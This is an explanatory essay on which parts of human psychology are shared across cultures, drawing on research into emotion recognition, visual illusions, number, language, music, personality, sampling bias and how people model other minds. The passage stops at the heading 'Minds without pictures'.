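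In a 2015 study, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues found that connections between visual areas in people born blind still follow the map of the visual field. Development can apparently lay out this map without sight, but it can't ensure that the brain uses the map for seeing.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether such cases show cortex taking on a new function. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that these cases mostly show the brain strengthening abilities and inputs it already had. One piece of evidence is a study in which Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted volunteers for five days. The volunteers' visual cortex began to respond to touch, then stopped within a day after the blindfolds came off. Nerve fibres can't grow across the brain and disappear that quickly, so the pathways must have been there already.

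EG's case also fits this view. Tuckute and colleagues note that young children usually respond to language with both hemispheres and that the left becomes dominant later. EG's right hemisphere may simply have kept a role in language that it would otherwise have partly lost.

The argument is less convincing for language in the visual cortex. An existing pathway explains how signals about speech could get there, but not why an area that normally analyses edges and motion should respond to the grammar of a sentence. Bedny has argued that the cortex is "pluripotent" at birth, meaning that the same tissue can take on very different functions depending on its inputs. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a function, and brain scans alone won't settle it because they show that an area is active, but not what it is computing.

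Both views are compatible with all humans inheriting the same developmental programme, but they differ in how much that programme specifies. Makin and Krakauer argue that each area has a fairly definite set of abilities from the start, while Bedny argues that visual cortex is visual in large part because it is connected to the eyes.

### From universal to innate

Finding a feature in every adult brain is poor evidence that genes alone produced it. We would be about as likely to find it in everyone if people learned it from an experience that everybody has.

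Comparisons are more informative when genes and experience vary separately. A feature present in newborns can't come from school or conversation, although babies hear sounds before birth. A feature's absence at birth is weaker evidence that it is learned, because some inherited traits appear late. If otherwise healthy people who lacked some experience also lack a feature, that experience is necessary for it, but genes may be necessary too. By these tests, upbringing has little effect on the broad layout of the networks but is necessary for the word region to develop.

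In 1987, the psychologist William Greenough and colleagues distinguished two ways that experience shapes development. "Experience-expectant" development relies on experience that every member of a species reliably had throughout its evolution, such as patterned light. This reliance can evolve because almost every individual has the experience. Other learning depends on what a particular individual happens to encounter.

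Tooby and Cosmides can accept all this, because they allow a developmental programme to depend on particular inputs, such as an ant's diet. But the shared-design claim is about every "normally developed" human, and normal development requires a great deal of input. If two children inherit the same programme for language but one is exposed to no language until the age of ten, they will probably not grow up with the same machinery for it.

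## What do people in all cultures share, and where do they differ?

Nearly all children grow up with a language, but what they see, hear and learn varies widely between societies. Some have picture books, straight walls and ten years of school, and others have none of these. If the recombination argument is right, the genes that build complex mental mechanisms are much the same in both groups. Comparing the two groups as adults can therefore show how a shared design develops with different inputs.

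As with Boas's masks, a trait found in every society can have more than one explanation. People may share a mechanism that produces it, as they probably do for smiling, or they may independently find the one good solution to a shared problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of spears, which people everywhere throw pointed end first without needing a gene for it. The trait may also have spread from one society to the next, which is how *Cultural Universals* (Singh, 2025) explains why dogs are so widespread. Researchers still struggle to separate the roles of biology and cultural transmission in music.

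A missing trait is also hard to interpret, because people may still have the psychological mechanisms behind it. Parents in a wide range of societies sing lullabies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay do not. Singh reports that they seem to have lost lullabies, along with other complex traditions, after their population shrank several times. The mechanisms for producing lullabies and responding to them still seem to be universal. Other mechanisms respond to local conditions. Sexual jealousy is much more severe in some societies than in others, apparently in part because societies differ in how much fathers invest in their children and how sure they can be that the children are theirs.

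### Grades of universality

In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed replacing the question "is it universal?" with three narrower ones. They compared the mind to a set of tools and asked whether a given tool exists everywhere and, if so, whether people everywhere use it for the same purpose and equally readily. The answers give four grades of universality.

| Grade | What people everywhere share | Example |
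|---|---|---|
| Not universal | Not even the tool | Doing sums on an imagined abacus |
| Existential universal | The tool, but not its use | Success makes North Americans persist at a task, while failure makes Japanese people persist |
| Functional universal | The tool and its use, but not how readily they use it | Paying a cost to punish someone unfair |
| Accessibility universal | The tool, its use and how readily they use it | Judging roughly which of two groups is larger |

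The near-identity claim would be true only if most of psychology belonged in the bottom row. The shared-design claim is much weaker and is consistent even with abacus use, a skill that people acquire with mental machinery they already have.

Norenzayan and Heine also pointed out that agreement between two groups is better evidence that a trait is universal when the groups differ more. If students in Toronto and Amsterdam give the same answers, the cause could be something they both learned at school.

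### Faces

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* claims that joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise go with the same facial expressions in every known culture, but this claim has not held up well. Yudkowsky calls the shared expressions a startling confirmation of evolutionary biology because they seem somewhat arbitrary. The inference is reasonable. People would not all arrive at the same arbitrary signal by solving the same problem, so if isolated peoples share it, they probably inherited it.

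The main evidence that people across cultures recognize the same emotions in faces came from Papua New Guinea. In a study published in 1971, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen looked for Fore people who had seen no films, spoke neither English nor Pidgin, and had never lived in a Western settlement. Each adult heard a short story, for example about a person whose child had died, and was asked to pick the matching face from three photographs. Most people picked the expected face for most emotions, but they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Between 64 and 87 percent of adults picked the fearful face when neither of the other two showed surprise, but only 28 to 52 percent did when one of them showed it. Guessing would have produced 33 percent.

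Ekman also did the experiment in reverse, asking Fore people to show how their own faces would look in such situations. In figures he published in 1972, Americans correctly identified 73 percent of the happy faces, but only 27 percent of the surprised ones and 18 percent of the fearful ones. Guessing among six emotions would be right 17 percent of the time. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* overstates these results when it reports that Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy.

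*Beyond Valence and Arousal* explains that a short list of answers can make people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose a participant can tell from a face only whether someone feels good or bad, and calm or worked up. After a story about a dead child, the participant sees a smile, a scowl and a downcast face, and picks the downcast one. The experimenter records that the participant recognised sadness, although the participant could tell only that the face looked unhappy and calm.

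In 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues gave 36 photographs of posed expressions to Americans and to Himba people, semi-nomadic herders in Namibia, and asked them to sort the faces by feeling, without supplying possible answers. The Americans' piles roughly matched the intended emotions. The Himba grouped smiling faces together, as well as neutral ones and, to some extent, wide-eyed ones, but they mixed up the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They often described a pile by what the people in it were doing, such as laughing, rather than by what they felt. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little evidence of universal recognition from two studies in Tanzania. Some of the Hadza described people with widened eyes as looking, without mentioning fear or surprise.

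Agreement can be weak even when people choose from a set of faces. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that children and adolescents in Spain picked the expected face 83 to 100 percent of the time. Young people matched smiles to happiness 58 percent of the time in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, and 56 percent of the time on Matemo Island in Mozambique. For the other emotions, they picked the expected face in 7 to 46 percent of trials in the Trobriands and 22 to 53 percent on Matemo.

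A gasping face with wide eyes seems to mean something different in the Trobriands. Westerners see fear in it, while young Trobrianders tended to see anger or threat. When researchers asked children to pick the threatening face from a set, Spanish children picked the scowl and Trobriand children were much more likely to pick the gasp, according to IFLScience. The Trobriand children probably understood the test, because Boston College reports evidence going back to the nineteenth century that Trobrianders portray the gasping face as a threat in the objects they make.

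Not everyone thinks that faces simply display emotions. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes how biologists in the 1970s stopped treating animal displays as outbursts of feeling, because an animal that kept revealing its feelings would not survive for long. They came to see displays as ways to influence whoever is watching. If human faces work like this, people could share the same muscles and movements but still use a gasp to warn someone off in one place and to ask for help in another.

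Larger studies have found more similarities between cultures. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* notes that East Asians often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Westerners do. It also describes a method Rachael Jack and colleagues used with Western Europeans and East Asians that doesn't depend on standard faces. A computer shows random combinations of facial movements, the viewer names any emotion they see, and the researchers work out which movements led to which answers. With more than 60 emotion words, Jack and colleagues found four broad patterns common to both cultures, with local variations on each.

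In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues published a study of the facial expressions people make, rather than how people read them. They used a program to identify 16 kinds of expression, and the situations in which they occurred, such as weddings and fireworks, in six million videos from 144 countries. About 70 percent of the pattern linking expressions to situations was the same across 12 regions of the world. However, the program was trained on the judgments of English-speaking raters in India, so it could only detect expressions they had names for. People who upload videos also tend to have seen many films, and may have learned some of their expressions from them.

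Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too strong. People in all the societies studied seem to connect smiles with happiness more often than chance, and most can tell from a face whether someone feels good or bad and how worked up they are. Nobody has shown that they all read the other five expressions alike, and how Trobrianders read a gasping face is a fairly clear case where they don't. But these results come from people reading photographs, so they don't show that Trobrianders in danger feel something other than fear, or even that their faces look different from other people's when they are afraid.

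### Lines, corners and circles

The Müller-Lyer illusion uses two equally long lines, one ending in fins that spread outwards and the other in ordinary arrowheads. The line with the spreading fins looks longer. Marshall Segall and colleagues showed drawings of this kind to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world and published the full results in 1966. People in Evanston, Illinois, were highly susceptible to the illusion, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly susceptible at all.

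Segall and colleagues proposed that carpentry explains why cultures differ in their susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion. The edges at the far corner of a room form spreading fins, and those at the near corner of a house form arrowheads. People who grow up among such corners may learn to see the line with spreading fins as further away, and therefore as longer, because the visual system enlarges things that seem far away. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) used the illusion as its leading example of how misleading samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies can be. It called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

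Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. Their most direct evidence comes from nine Indian children and teenagers with dense cataracts, apparently since birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and soon after the eyepatch came off, all nine chose the line with spreading fins as the longer one, in every version of the figure. If they had been guessing on a single version, the chance of all nine choosing that line would have been 1 in 512. Henrich and others had objected that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in life. But the same illusion occurs in touch. For blindfolded sighted people, the raised line with arrowheads has to be about 1.3 times as long as the other before the two feel equal, and the ratio for vision is 1.28. People born blind feel the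 illusion at least as strongly, including several who can't tell light from dark.

Guppies are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion too. In one experiment, guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the one with spreading fins. They had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, where the only corners were the tank's own transparent ones, seen from the inside. The illusion also works with semicircles or groups of dots in place of the fins. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in scenes of grass, trees and hills, and found that lines with spreading fins in an image tended to come from longer objects. Scenes with buildings showed the same bias, but it was no stronger. So people in the Kalahari could apparently learn the same things about such lines as people in Evanston.

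The results from the 16 groups still need an explanation. Amir and Firestone checked the original descriptions of where these people lived and found that most lived among plenty of right angles.

| Group | Typical dwelling | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| San, southern Africa | Semicircular windbreaks | Among the weakest |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | Rectangular, with rectangular doors and windows | Among the weakest |
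| Ijaw, Niger Delta | Nearly perfectly rectangular | Below average |
| Zulu, South Africa | Mostly round, up to a quarter rectangular | Slightly above average |
| Residents of Evanston, USA | Modern American housing | Strong |

Segall and colleagues had also excluded people who chose the illusory line every time, reasoning that an attentive person should waver on some drawings. Together with their other rules, this removed more than half the participants in some groups. When everyone is included, the Zulu score is close to the Western scores. One experimenter admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Other researchers found the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts. In 1905 W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, experienced the illusion more strongly than the English.

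There is very strong evidence that culture doesn't create the illusion, but weaker evidence that culture has no influence on it. The cataract patients said only which line looked longer, so their answers can't show whether experience later changes the size of the illusion. Amir and Firestone acknowledge that Segall and colleagues sometimes claimed only that carpentry enhances it. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, the illusion is probably at least a functional universal, but the old data are too messy to show whether it is more than that.

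The Coffer illusion has produced a much larger difference. Most Western viewers first see a grid of rectangular wooden panels, but there are also circles between the panels. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 percent of participants in the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96 percent of those in traditional Himba villages saw only circles or saw circles first. According to blue News (2025), 81 percent of the Americans and Britons saw only rectangles, and 48 percent of the villagers saw only circles. If those figures are right, about half the villagers saw the circles first and then the rectangles, while only about one in six of the Western viewers saw the rectangles first and then the circles. Since many people in both groups could see both shapes, the groups seem to differ in which shape they see more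 readily, not in what their visual systems can do.

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, tested more illusions on people from British and American cities, a growing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and present the results as a reply to Amir and Firestone. Differences between the groups included how they saw the café wall illusion, in which rows of offset tiles make parallel lines look slanted, and how they mentally completed partly hidden shapes. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* adds that rural Namibians often failed to see things obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa.

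These results make it hard to maintain that everyone sees pictures alike, though they don't rescue the carpentry theory of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Their cause is still uncertain. Traditional Himba huts are round, which fits an explanation based on buildings, but villagers also differ from city dwellers in schooling and in how often they look at pictures. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that more research is needed to attribute the Coffer result to the shapes of buildings.

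Schooling may affect how strongly people experience the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. Himba adults from remote villages experience it less strongly than English adults and so judge the sizes more accurately. *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, reports that town children fall for the illusion more often than children in remote Himba villages, and that the researchers attribute the difference to school. A comparison of Americans and Chinese people found no strong difference in this illusion, as one would expect if schooling or familiarity with pictures is what matters. The two groups did describe pictures differently, with Chinese participants saying more about the background and Americans more about the objects in front.

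### Counting and grammar

Evidence from two Amazonian peoples suggests that exact number is not a basic part of the human mind, though people who can count may easily assume it is. One of these peoples, the Pirahã of Brazil, has no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that Pirahã adults could match a row of two or three objects with the same number of batteries, but made more errors as the numbers rose. Their answers were still roughly right, so they were tracking quantity in some way.

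In a 2008 study, Michael Frank and colleagues repeated the tests. When they added spools of thread one by one, Pirahã speakers used the word that linguists had translated as "one" for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used the same word for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few". The Pirahã in this study could accurately match up to ten objects they could see, and failed mainly when they had to remember a quantity they could no longer see. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for storing exact quantities in memory. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found that Pirahã in another village made errors even in the simple matching task. They suggested that the villagers in the 2008 study had been more accurate because of earlier lessons with invented number words.

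The Munduruku, also in Brazil, have words for numbers up to about five, but they use their word for five, roughly "a handful", for anything from five to nine. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues asked them which of two clouds of up to 80 dots was larger. The Munduruku did nearly as well as French adults. In both groups, success depended on the ratio between the numbers, so 40 and 50 are about as hard to tell apart as 8 and 10. The Munduruku could also add two clouds approximately. But when they had to say exactly how many dots remained after some had left a container, they did much worse than the French, even though the answer was never more than two.

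People everywhere seem to have much the same sense of approximate quantity, while exact counting is an invention that only some societies have. We would expect this if people share a mechanism but learn to do different things with it. A scientist who had tested only French adults could easily have mistaken exact counting for the shared mechanism.

All peoples have language, but it is much less clear what all languages have in common. Singh mentions that linguists have found evidence against many supposed universals, including personal pronouns and tense marking. A test of 20 languages also found no common ranking of the senses by how well people put them into words. Western writers since Aristotle had supposed that people everywhere are best at describing sights and sounds, and worst at describing smells.

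Most proposed universals of grammar are conditional. For example, a language that puts the verb before the object, as English does in "ate fish", usually also has prepositions, as in "in Tokyo". Japanese reverses both, so its speakers say the equivalent of "fish ate" and "Tokyo in". Simply counting the languages that fit such a rule can overstate the evidence for it. If forty related languages have the same two features, they may have inherited both from one ancestor, which would make them one piece of evidence instead of forty. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other.

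In a 2025 study, Annemarie Verkerk and colleagues tested 191 proposed universals on a database of more than 1,700 languages, using family trees and maps to allow for both common descent and contact. About a third had statistical support, many of them rules about word order like the one above. Languages in different families had repeatedly changed in the directions these rules predict, so cultural spread can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't show that people have inborn rules of grammar. Languages may keep developing consistent word orders because human memory and attention, which are similar everywhere, make such orders easier to learn or understand.

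### Songs and rhythms

Samuel Mehr and colleagues looked for music in ethnographers' descriptions of 315 societies and found it in every one. For their main analysis, published in 2019, they used nearly 5,000 passages about songs from 60 societies. The songs differed mainly in how formal, exciting and religious the occasion was, and these differences were larger within societies than between them. So the average society has both solemn and lively songs, and a visitor who hears only one ceremony might overestimate how much that society's range of songs differs from others'.

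They also collected recordings of lullabies, dance songs, healing songs and love songs from 86 societies, and asked about 29,000 people online what each song was for. The listeners were right about 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. People can therefore hear something of a song's purpose across cultures, but they usually misidentify it. The listeners took the test in English, and many probably knew the same kinds of music.

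Nori Jacoby and colleagues (2024) tested 39 groups in 15 countries, from students to villagers in the Amazon. They tested listeners in their own countries, using a task that needs hardly any words. Each participant heard a random rhythm of three intervals, repeated several times, and tapped along. The computer then played back the tapped rhythm, and the participant tapped along again. After a few rounds, as in a game of telephone, the rhythm had drifted towards whatever the listener found natural.

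In every group the rhythms clustered around simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2 (two short intervals and a long one). People seem to hear rhythms in categories, much as they hear speech sounds. But the groups differed in which ratios the rhythms clustered around most, often in line with their own music. Clustering around uneven patterns such as 2:2:3 was stronger in some places whose music uses them. This is one of the best examples of a shared mechanism with local variation, because the same test shows both. The test can't rule out that people everywhere learn the categories from music, because there is no society without music to test, and even the Northern Aché, who lost lullabies, have other songs.

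### Does everybody have five dimensions of personality?

People filling in a personality questionnaire rate how well descriptions such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot" fit them. Psychologists look for groups of answers that go together. People who call themselves talkative tend to call themselves outgoing too, but those answers are little help in predicting whether they worry. In rich countries the answers usually fall into five groups, called the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

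Michael Gurven and colleagues gave a translated questionnaire to 632 adults among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia. They reported in 2013 that the answers did not group into the Big Five personality traits, and that answers expected to correlate often didn't. The best description had two dimensions, roughly how sociable and helpful a person is and how hard-working they are.

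People who have rarely or never filled in a questionnaire may answer it in odd ways, for instance by agreeing with everything. Gurven and colleagues checked for this. When they left out the reverse-worded items, something like three of the five dimensions appeared, but the fit remained poor. The five dimensions also didn't appear when another 430 people rated their husbands or wives, or among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school. These checks make it less likely that bad measurement explains the whole result, but they don't rule it out. In 2019, Rachid Laajaj and colleagues examined data from nearly 95,000 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. They found that Big Five questions worked badly in face-to-face surveys but well in internet surveys from the same countries.

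The Tsimane result is only weak evidence against the shared-design claim, because the Big Five summarise how differences between people go together rather than describing mechanisms. How those differences go together may depend on the lives people lead. In a society with many occupations, a sociable person can sell things and a careful one can keep accounts, so the two traits can develop separately. Among the Tsimane, nearly everyone does the same kinds of work with the same neighbours. Singh cites research on 115 nations that links the variety of social roles to the structure of personality in this way. The result is a bigger problem for attempts to find evolved personality types by studying the Big Five, since a fixed set of inherited types should produce the same pattern everywhere.

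### The people psychologists study

Henrich and colleagues asked how well findings from American university students apply to humans in general. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals, which found that 96 percent of study participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12 percent of the world's population. They estimated that an American undergraduate was over 4,000 times as likely to take part in a psychology study as a person outside the West.

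Their paper makes two claims that need separate evidence. The modest claim is that narrow samples can't support conclusions about all humans. The Himba sorting task and the Amazonian counting tests make this hard to dispute, even without the Müller-Lyer illusion, the paper's best-known example. The bolder claim is that WEIRD people are unusual, often at the extreme end of the human range. This has to be shown separately for each trait, and the illusion no longer supports it.

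Many Labs 2, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2018, is the largest test of whether it matters where participants come from. The researchers repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings held up. Most experiments worked either nearly everywhere or nowhere, and results differed little between samples from more and less WEIRD countries. If culture mattered a great deal, the same experiment should have worked in some places and failed in others.

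The researchers measured the variation with tau, the standard deviation of an effect's true size across samples. Only one of the 28 findings had a tau above 0.2. If two conditions in an experiment differed by half a standard deviation on average and tau were 0.1, the true difference would be between about 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations in 95 percent of places. The effect would vary in size but would nearly always be present.

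However, nearly half of the findings did not replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist can't vary in size. The researchers found variation mostly among the larger effects. The experiments also had to be ones that could run on a computer, in translation, in a short session, which favours tasks that make sense to anyone used to tests.

The bigger limitation is that most participants were university students or people recruited online. A student in Turkey and one in Texas may differ in language and religion, but both can read, have spent more than ten years in school, and know what a multiple-choice question is. These experiences separate both of them from a Himba herder. Adding more countries doesn't help much if the participants in every country share these experiences.

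Jacoby and colleagues tested students and online participants as well as villagers and traditional musicians, so they could check how much the choice of participants affects the results. Students and online participants in non-Western countries tended to have rhythm preferences like those of Americans, and often unlike those of other people in their own country. If the study had included only students and internet users, it would have found much less variation. The personality surveys also gave different results depending on who was sampled and how. In the same countries, the questions measured the intended traits online but not face to face.

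Many Labs 2 is therefore good evidence that nationality makes little difference to many laboratory effects among people with similar schooling. This counts against explaining every difference between two groups of students by their national cultures. But the study doesn't show how the same experiments would turn out among the hundreds of millions of adults who can't read.

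## How do people model other human minds, and where do they go wrong?

Psychologists make a mistake when they test only students and then write about humans in general. Anyone who wonders what a neighbour is thinking can make the same mistake on a smaller scale, because they can study only their own mind from the inside, and it may not be typical. How much this matters depends on how people work out what others think, which philosophers and psychologists have argued about since the 1980s.

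### Simulation and theory

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed that people understand one another by simulation. To guess an opponent's next move, a chess player imagines having the opponent's pieces and aims, decides what to do, and expects the opponent to do the same. According to the rival account, called the "theory-theory", people apply generalisations about minds, usually without being able to state them. One of these might be that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Some supporters think children work out such rules from evidence, and others think the core of them is innate.

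The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares predicting people by theory and by simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or can build a model and test it. Simulating another mind takes little effort because people can use their own mind as the model instead of building one. A person can simulate a friend's decision knowing only what the friend wants and believes, because their own mind weighs money against pride, whereas predicting the decision by theory requires knowing how people weigh the two.

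But a model is useful only if it works like the original. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that it is different because people resemble each other, so a person can use their own mind to simulate someone else's but has nothing similar to simulate a bridge with. Frank Jackson then argued that people who simulate others must be relying on a theory after all, namely that humans are alike. One answer is that the likeness has to exist but nobody has to know about it, just as a cook can dissolve salt in water without knowing any chemistry.

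If the shared-design claim is true, simulation should be good at predicting what kind of reaction someone will have and worse at predicting how strong it will be. A short-tempered person who imagines being insulted will correctly expect others to get angry, but will probably expect too much anger. Simulation has limits even between people of identical design. Heal points out that people can't work out the effects of a drug by imagining having swallowed it; they need information about the drug.

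Several findings suggest that people use their own minds to model other people's. When Huntington's disease damages patients' ability to feel disgust, they also have trouble recognising it in faces, although they can see the faces well enough and know what disgust is. Three-month-old babies normally can't grasp objects and don't seem to understand the goal of a hand that does. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* reports that babies who have practised picking things up with sticky mittens do understand it. The same paper reports that adults who learned the answers to trivia questions and then forgot them were more likely to think their peers knew those answers than answers they themselves had never learned, presumably because the questions still felt familiar.

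Other mistakes are hard to explain by simulation. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, describes an experiment by Ted Ruffman in which a four-year-old and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watched somebody move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knew it was green. The child was then asked what colour the adult thought it was. A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult didn't know, and one who simulated badly would say green. Most of the children said red. They seem to have applied a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

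Adults have their own faulty rules. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and then predicted their partner's ratings. They claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their partners would claim more of the credit and less of the blame. If they had used themselves as the model, they would have expected their partners to be as fair as they were. They apparently relied on a cynical generalisation about other people instead.

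*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* explains such results without requiring a theory of mind, but many researchers now accept a mixture of the two accounts. Saxe suggests that people need some theory even to set up a simulation, because they have to know which of their own beliefs to replace. The mixture may depend on whom they are thinking about. *Perspective taking in the human brain* reports that people use partly different brain regions to think about those they consider similar to themselves and those they consider different. The region for similar people overlaps with one active when people remember their own past. This fits the idea that people simulate those who seem like them and theorise about others, though overlapping activity is only indirect evidence.

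### How many people would do the same?

The best-known evidence that people rely too much on themselves when predicting what others will do comes from *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). In one experiment, a researcher asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse without losing course credit. Those who agreed guessed that 62 percent of their peers would agree, while those who refused guessed that 67 percent would refuse. Other students read about imaginary choices, such as whether to let a supermarket use a film of them in an advertisement. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

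| Choice | Students who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70 | 61 | 43 |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50 | 64 | 23 |
| Appear in the advertisement (imagined) | 66 | 76 | 57 |
| Write a paper alone, not in a group (imagined) | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| Pay a speeding fine without a fight (imagined) | 46 | 72 | 52 |

The effect is the gap between the last two columns, which can exist even when some people underestimate how many others agree with them. For example, the students who wanted to write a paper alone were in a larger majority than they thought.

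In another of the experiments, students answered questions about their habits, problems and opinions. For 32 of 34 questions, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than the other students did. Students who often thought about dying guessed that 44 percent of students did, and the others guessed 26 percent. The differences were small for everyday activities such as watching television and playing tennis, perhaps because students can see how often their friends do these things.

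The students' own choices also affected how they judged other people's characters. Those who had refused to wear the sign drew strong conclusions about the personality of somebody who had agreed, and weaker ones about somebody who had refused. Those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. It seems people tend to see their own choice as a natural response to the situation, and the opposite choice as needing a special explanation.

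### A sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought there was much less wrong with the students' reasoning than the name "false consensus" implies. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates an argument from ten years earlier. Two people each draw one chip from a bag containing an unknown mixture of blue and red, and one gets a blue chip and the other a red one. They should then give different estimates of how many chips are blue, because they have seen different evidence. Refusing to learn from one chip would be irrational, since anyone who did so would also learn nothing from the next one, or from a hundred thousand. A student's own choice is also a sample of one, and it is as informative about Stanford students as any other student's choice.

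The size of the reasonable difference depends on what people know in advance. If every possible mixture is equally likely, and k of the n chips drawn so far are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 67 percent after one blue chip and 33 percent after one red chip, a gap of 33 points. In the experiment with the signs, the two groups' average estimates of how many would agree were 62 and 33 percent, a gap of 29 points. Perfect reasoners would show a gap at least that large if they knew nothing else about their fellow students. But the students did know something else about them, so the gap should have been smaller.

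In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people treat themselves as just one case among many. They described the sign experiment to students and asked what share of the participants had agreed. Students who said they would have agreed themselves gave estimates 20 points higher than those who said they would have refused. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally twenty. By the formula above, twenty people who all agreed should push everyone's estimate over 90 percent and shrink the gap to four or five points. Instead, the first group guessed 67 percent and the second guessed 52 percent, a gap of 15 points.

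In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked students how many American adults would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry". The students' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the facts. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01, so almost all their accuracy had come from using themselves as a guide. But students with unusual answers relied on themselves just as much as students with typical ones. Explaining the bias to students in advance made no difference.

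So Dawes was right that people should use themselves as evidence, but they give that evidence too much weight. Suppose that 70 percent of a group would answer yes to some question. Two members picked at random will agree if both say yes (0.7 × 0.7) or both say no (0.3 × 0.3), so a member who assumes that another would give the same answer will be right 58 percent of the time on average, which is better than tossing a coin. But people in the majority will be right 70 percent of the time and people in the minority only 30 percent, and they can't tell by introspection which they belong to.

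If the other person comes from a group where only 30 percent would say yes, the assumption is right 42 percent of the time, and a coin does better. In general, if the shares who say yes in the two groups are p and q, the chance of agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In a uniform group, where 95 percent of people answer yes to a question, members who assume that others would answer as they do will be right about 90 percent of the time and will get very little practice at noticing when they are wrong. When they meet someone from a group where only 5 percent answer yes, they will be wrong about 90 percent of the time.

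Dawes cites real examples of both cases from Stephen Hoch, who asked people to predict how consumers would answer a survey. Consumers would have predicted more accurately if they had relied more on their own answers, as would business students, whose tastes ran opposite to those of consumers in general, if they had relied less on theirs.

### Adjusting too little

People often know that others see things differently and try to allow for it. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until they reach an answer that seems plausible. They therefore stop at the plausible answer closest to their own view, and so tend to adjust too little.

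In the first experiment, students read that a man called Tom had seen a comedian and either loved or hated the show. They then heard a phone message in which Tom said a friend had to see for himself "how hilarious he really is". One group judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, and another judged whether the friend, who didn't know what Tom thought of the show, would hear sarcasm. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), the first group averaged 0.61 when Tom had hated the show and −0.52 when he had loved it. The second group averaged 0.34 and −0.27. The friend heard the same message either way, so the second group's two averages should have been equal. The students had made only about half the necessary adjustment for what the friend didn't know.

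People adjusted more when they had more time or an incentive to be accurate. In a second experiment with the same messages, students who had three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66 percent of the time after a bad experience and 28 percent after a good one. Students told to take their time expected it 50 and 45 percent of the time, which were not reliably different. In a third experiment, people tasted Coke and Pepsi knowing which was which, then estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. In a small test, 50 percent could, no better than guessing. The average estimate was 65 percent, but it fell to 54 percent when the most accurate answer would win a $50 gift certificate.

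Effort helped people in the experiments by Epley and colleagues, but explaining the bias didn't help Krueger and Clement's students. This is probably because the people in the Epley experiments knew exactly what they had to allow for, such as the friend's ignorance of what Tom thought. Someone who likes poetry and wonders how many others do doesn't know what differences to allow for. People can adjust only for differences they have heard of, and some large differences between minds went unnoticed for a very long time.

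### Minds without pictures

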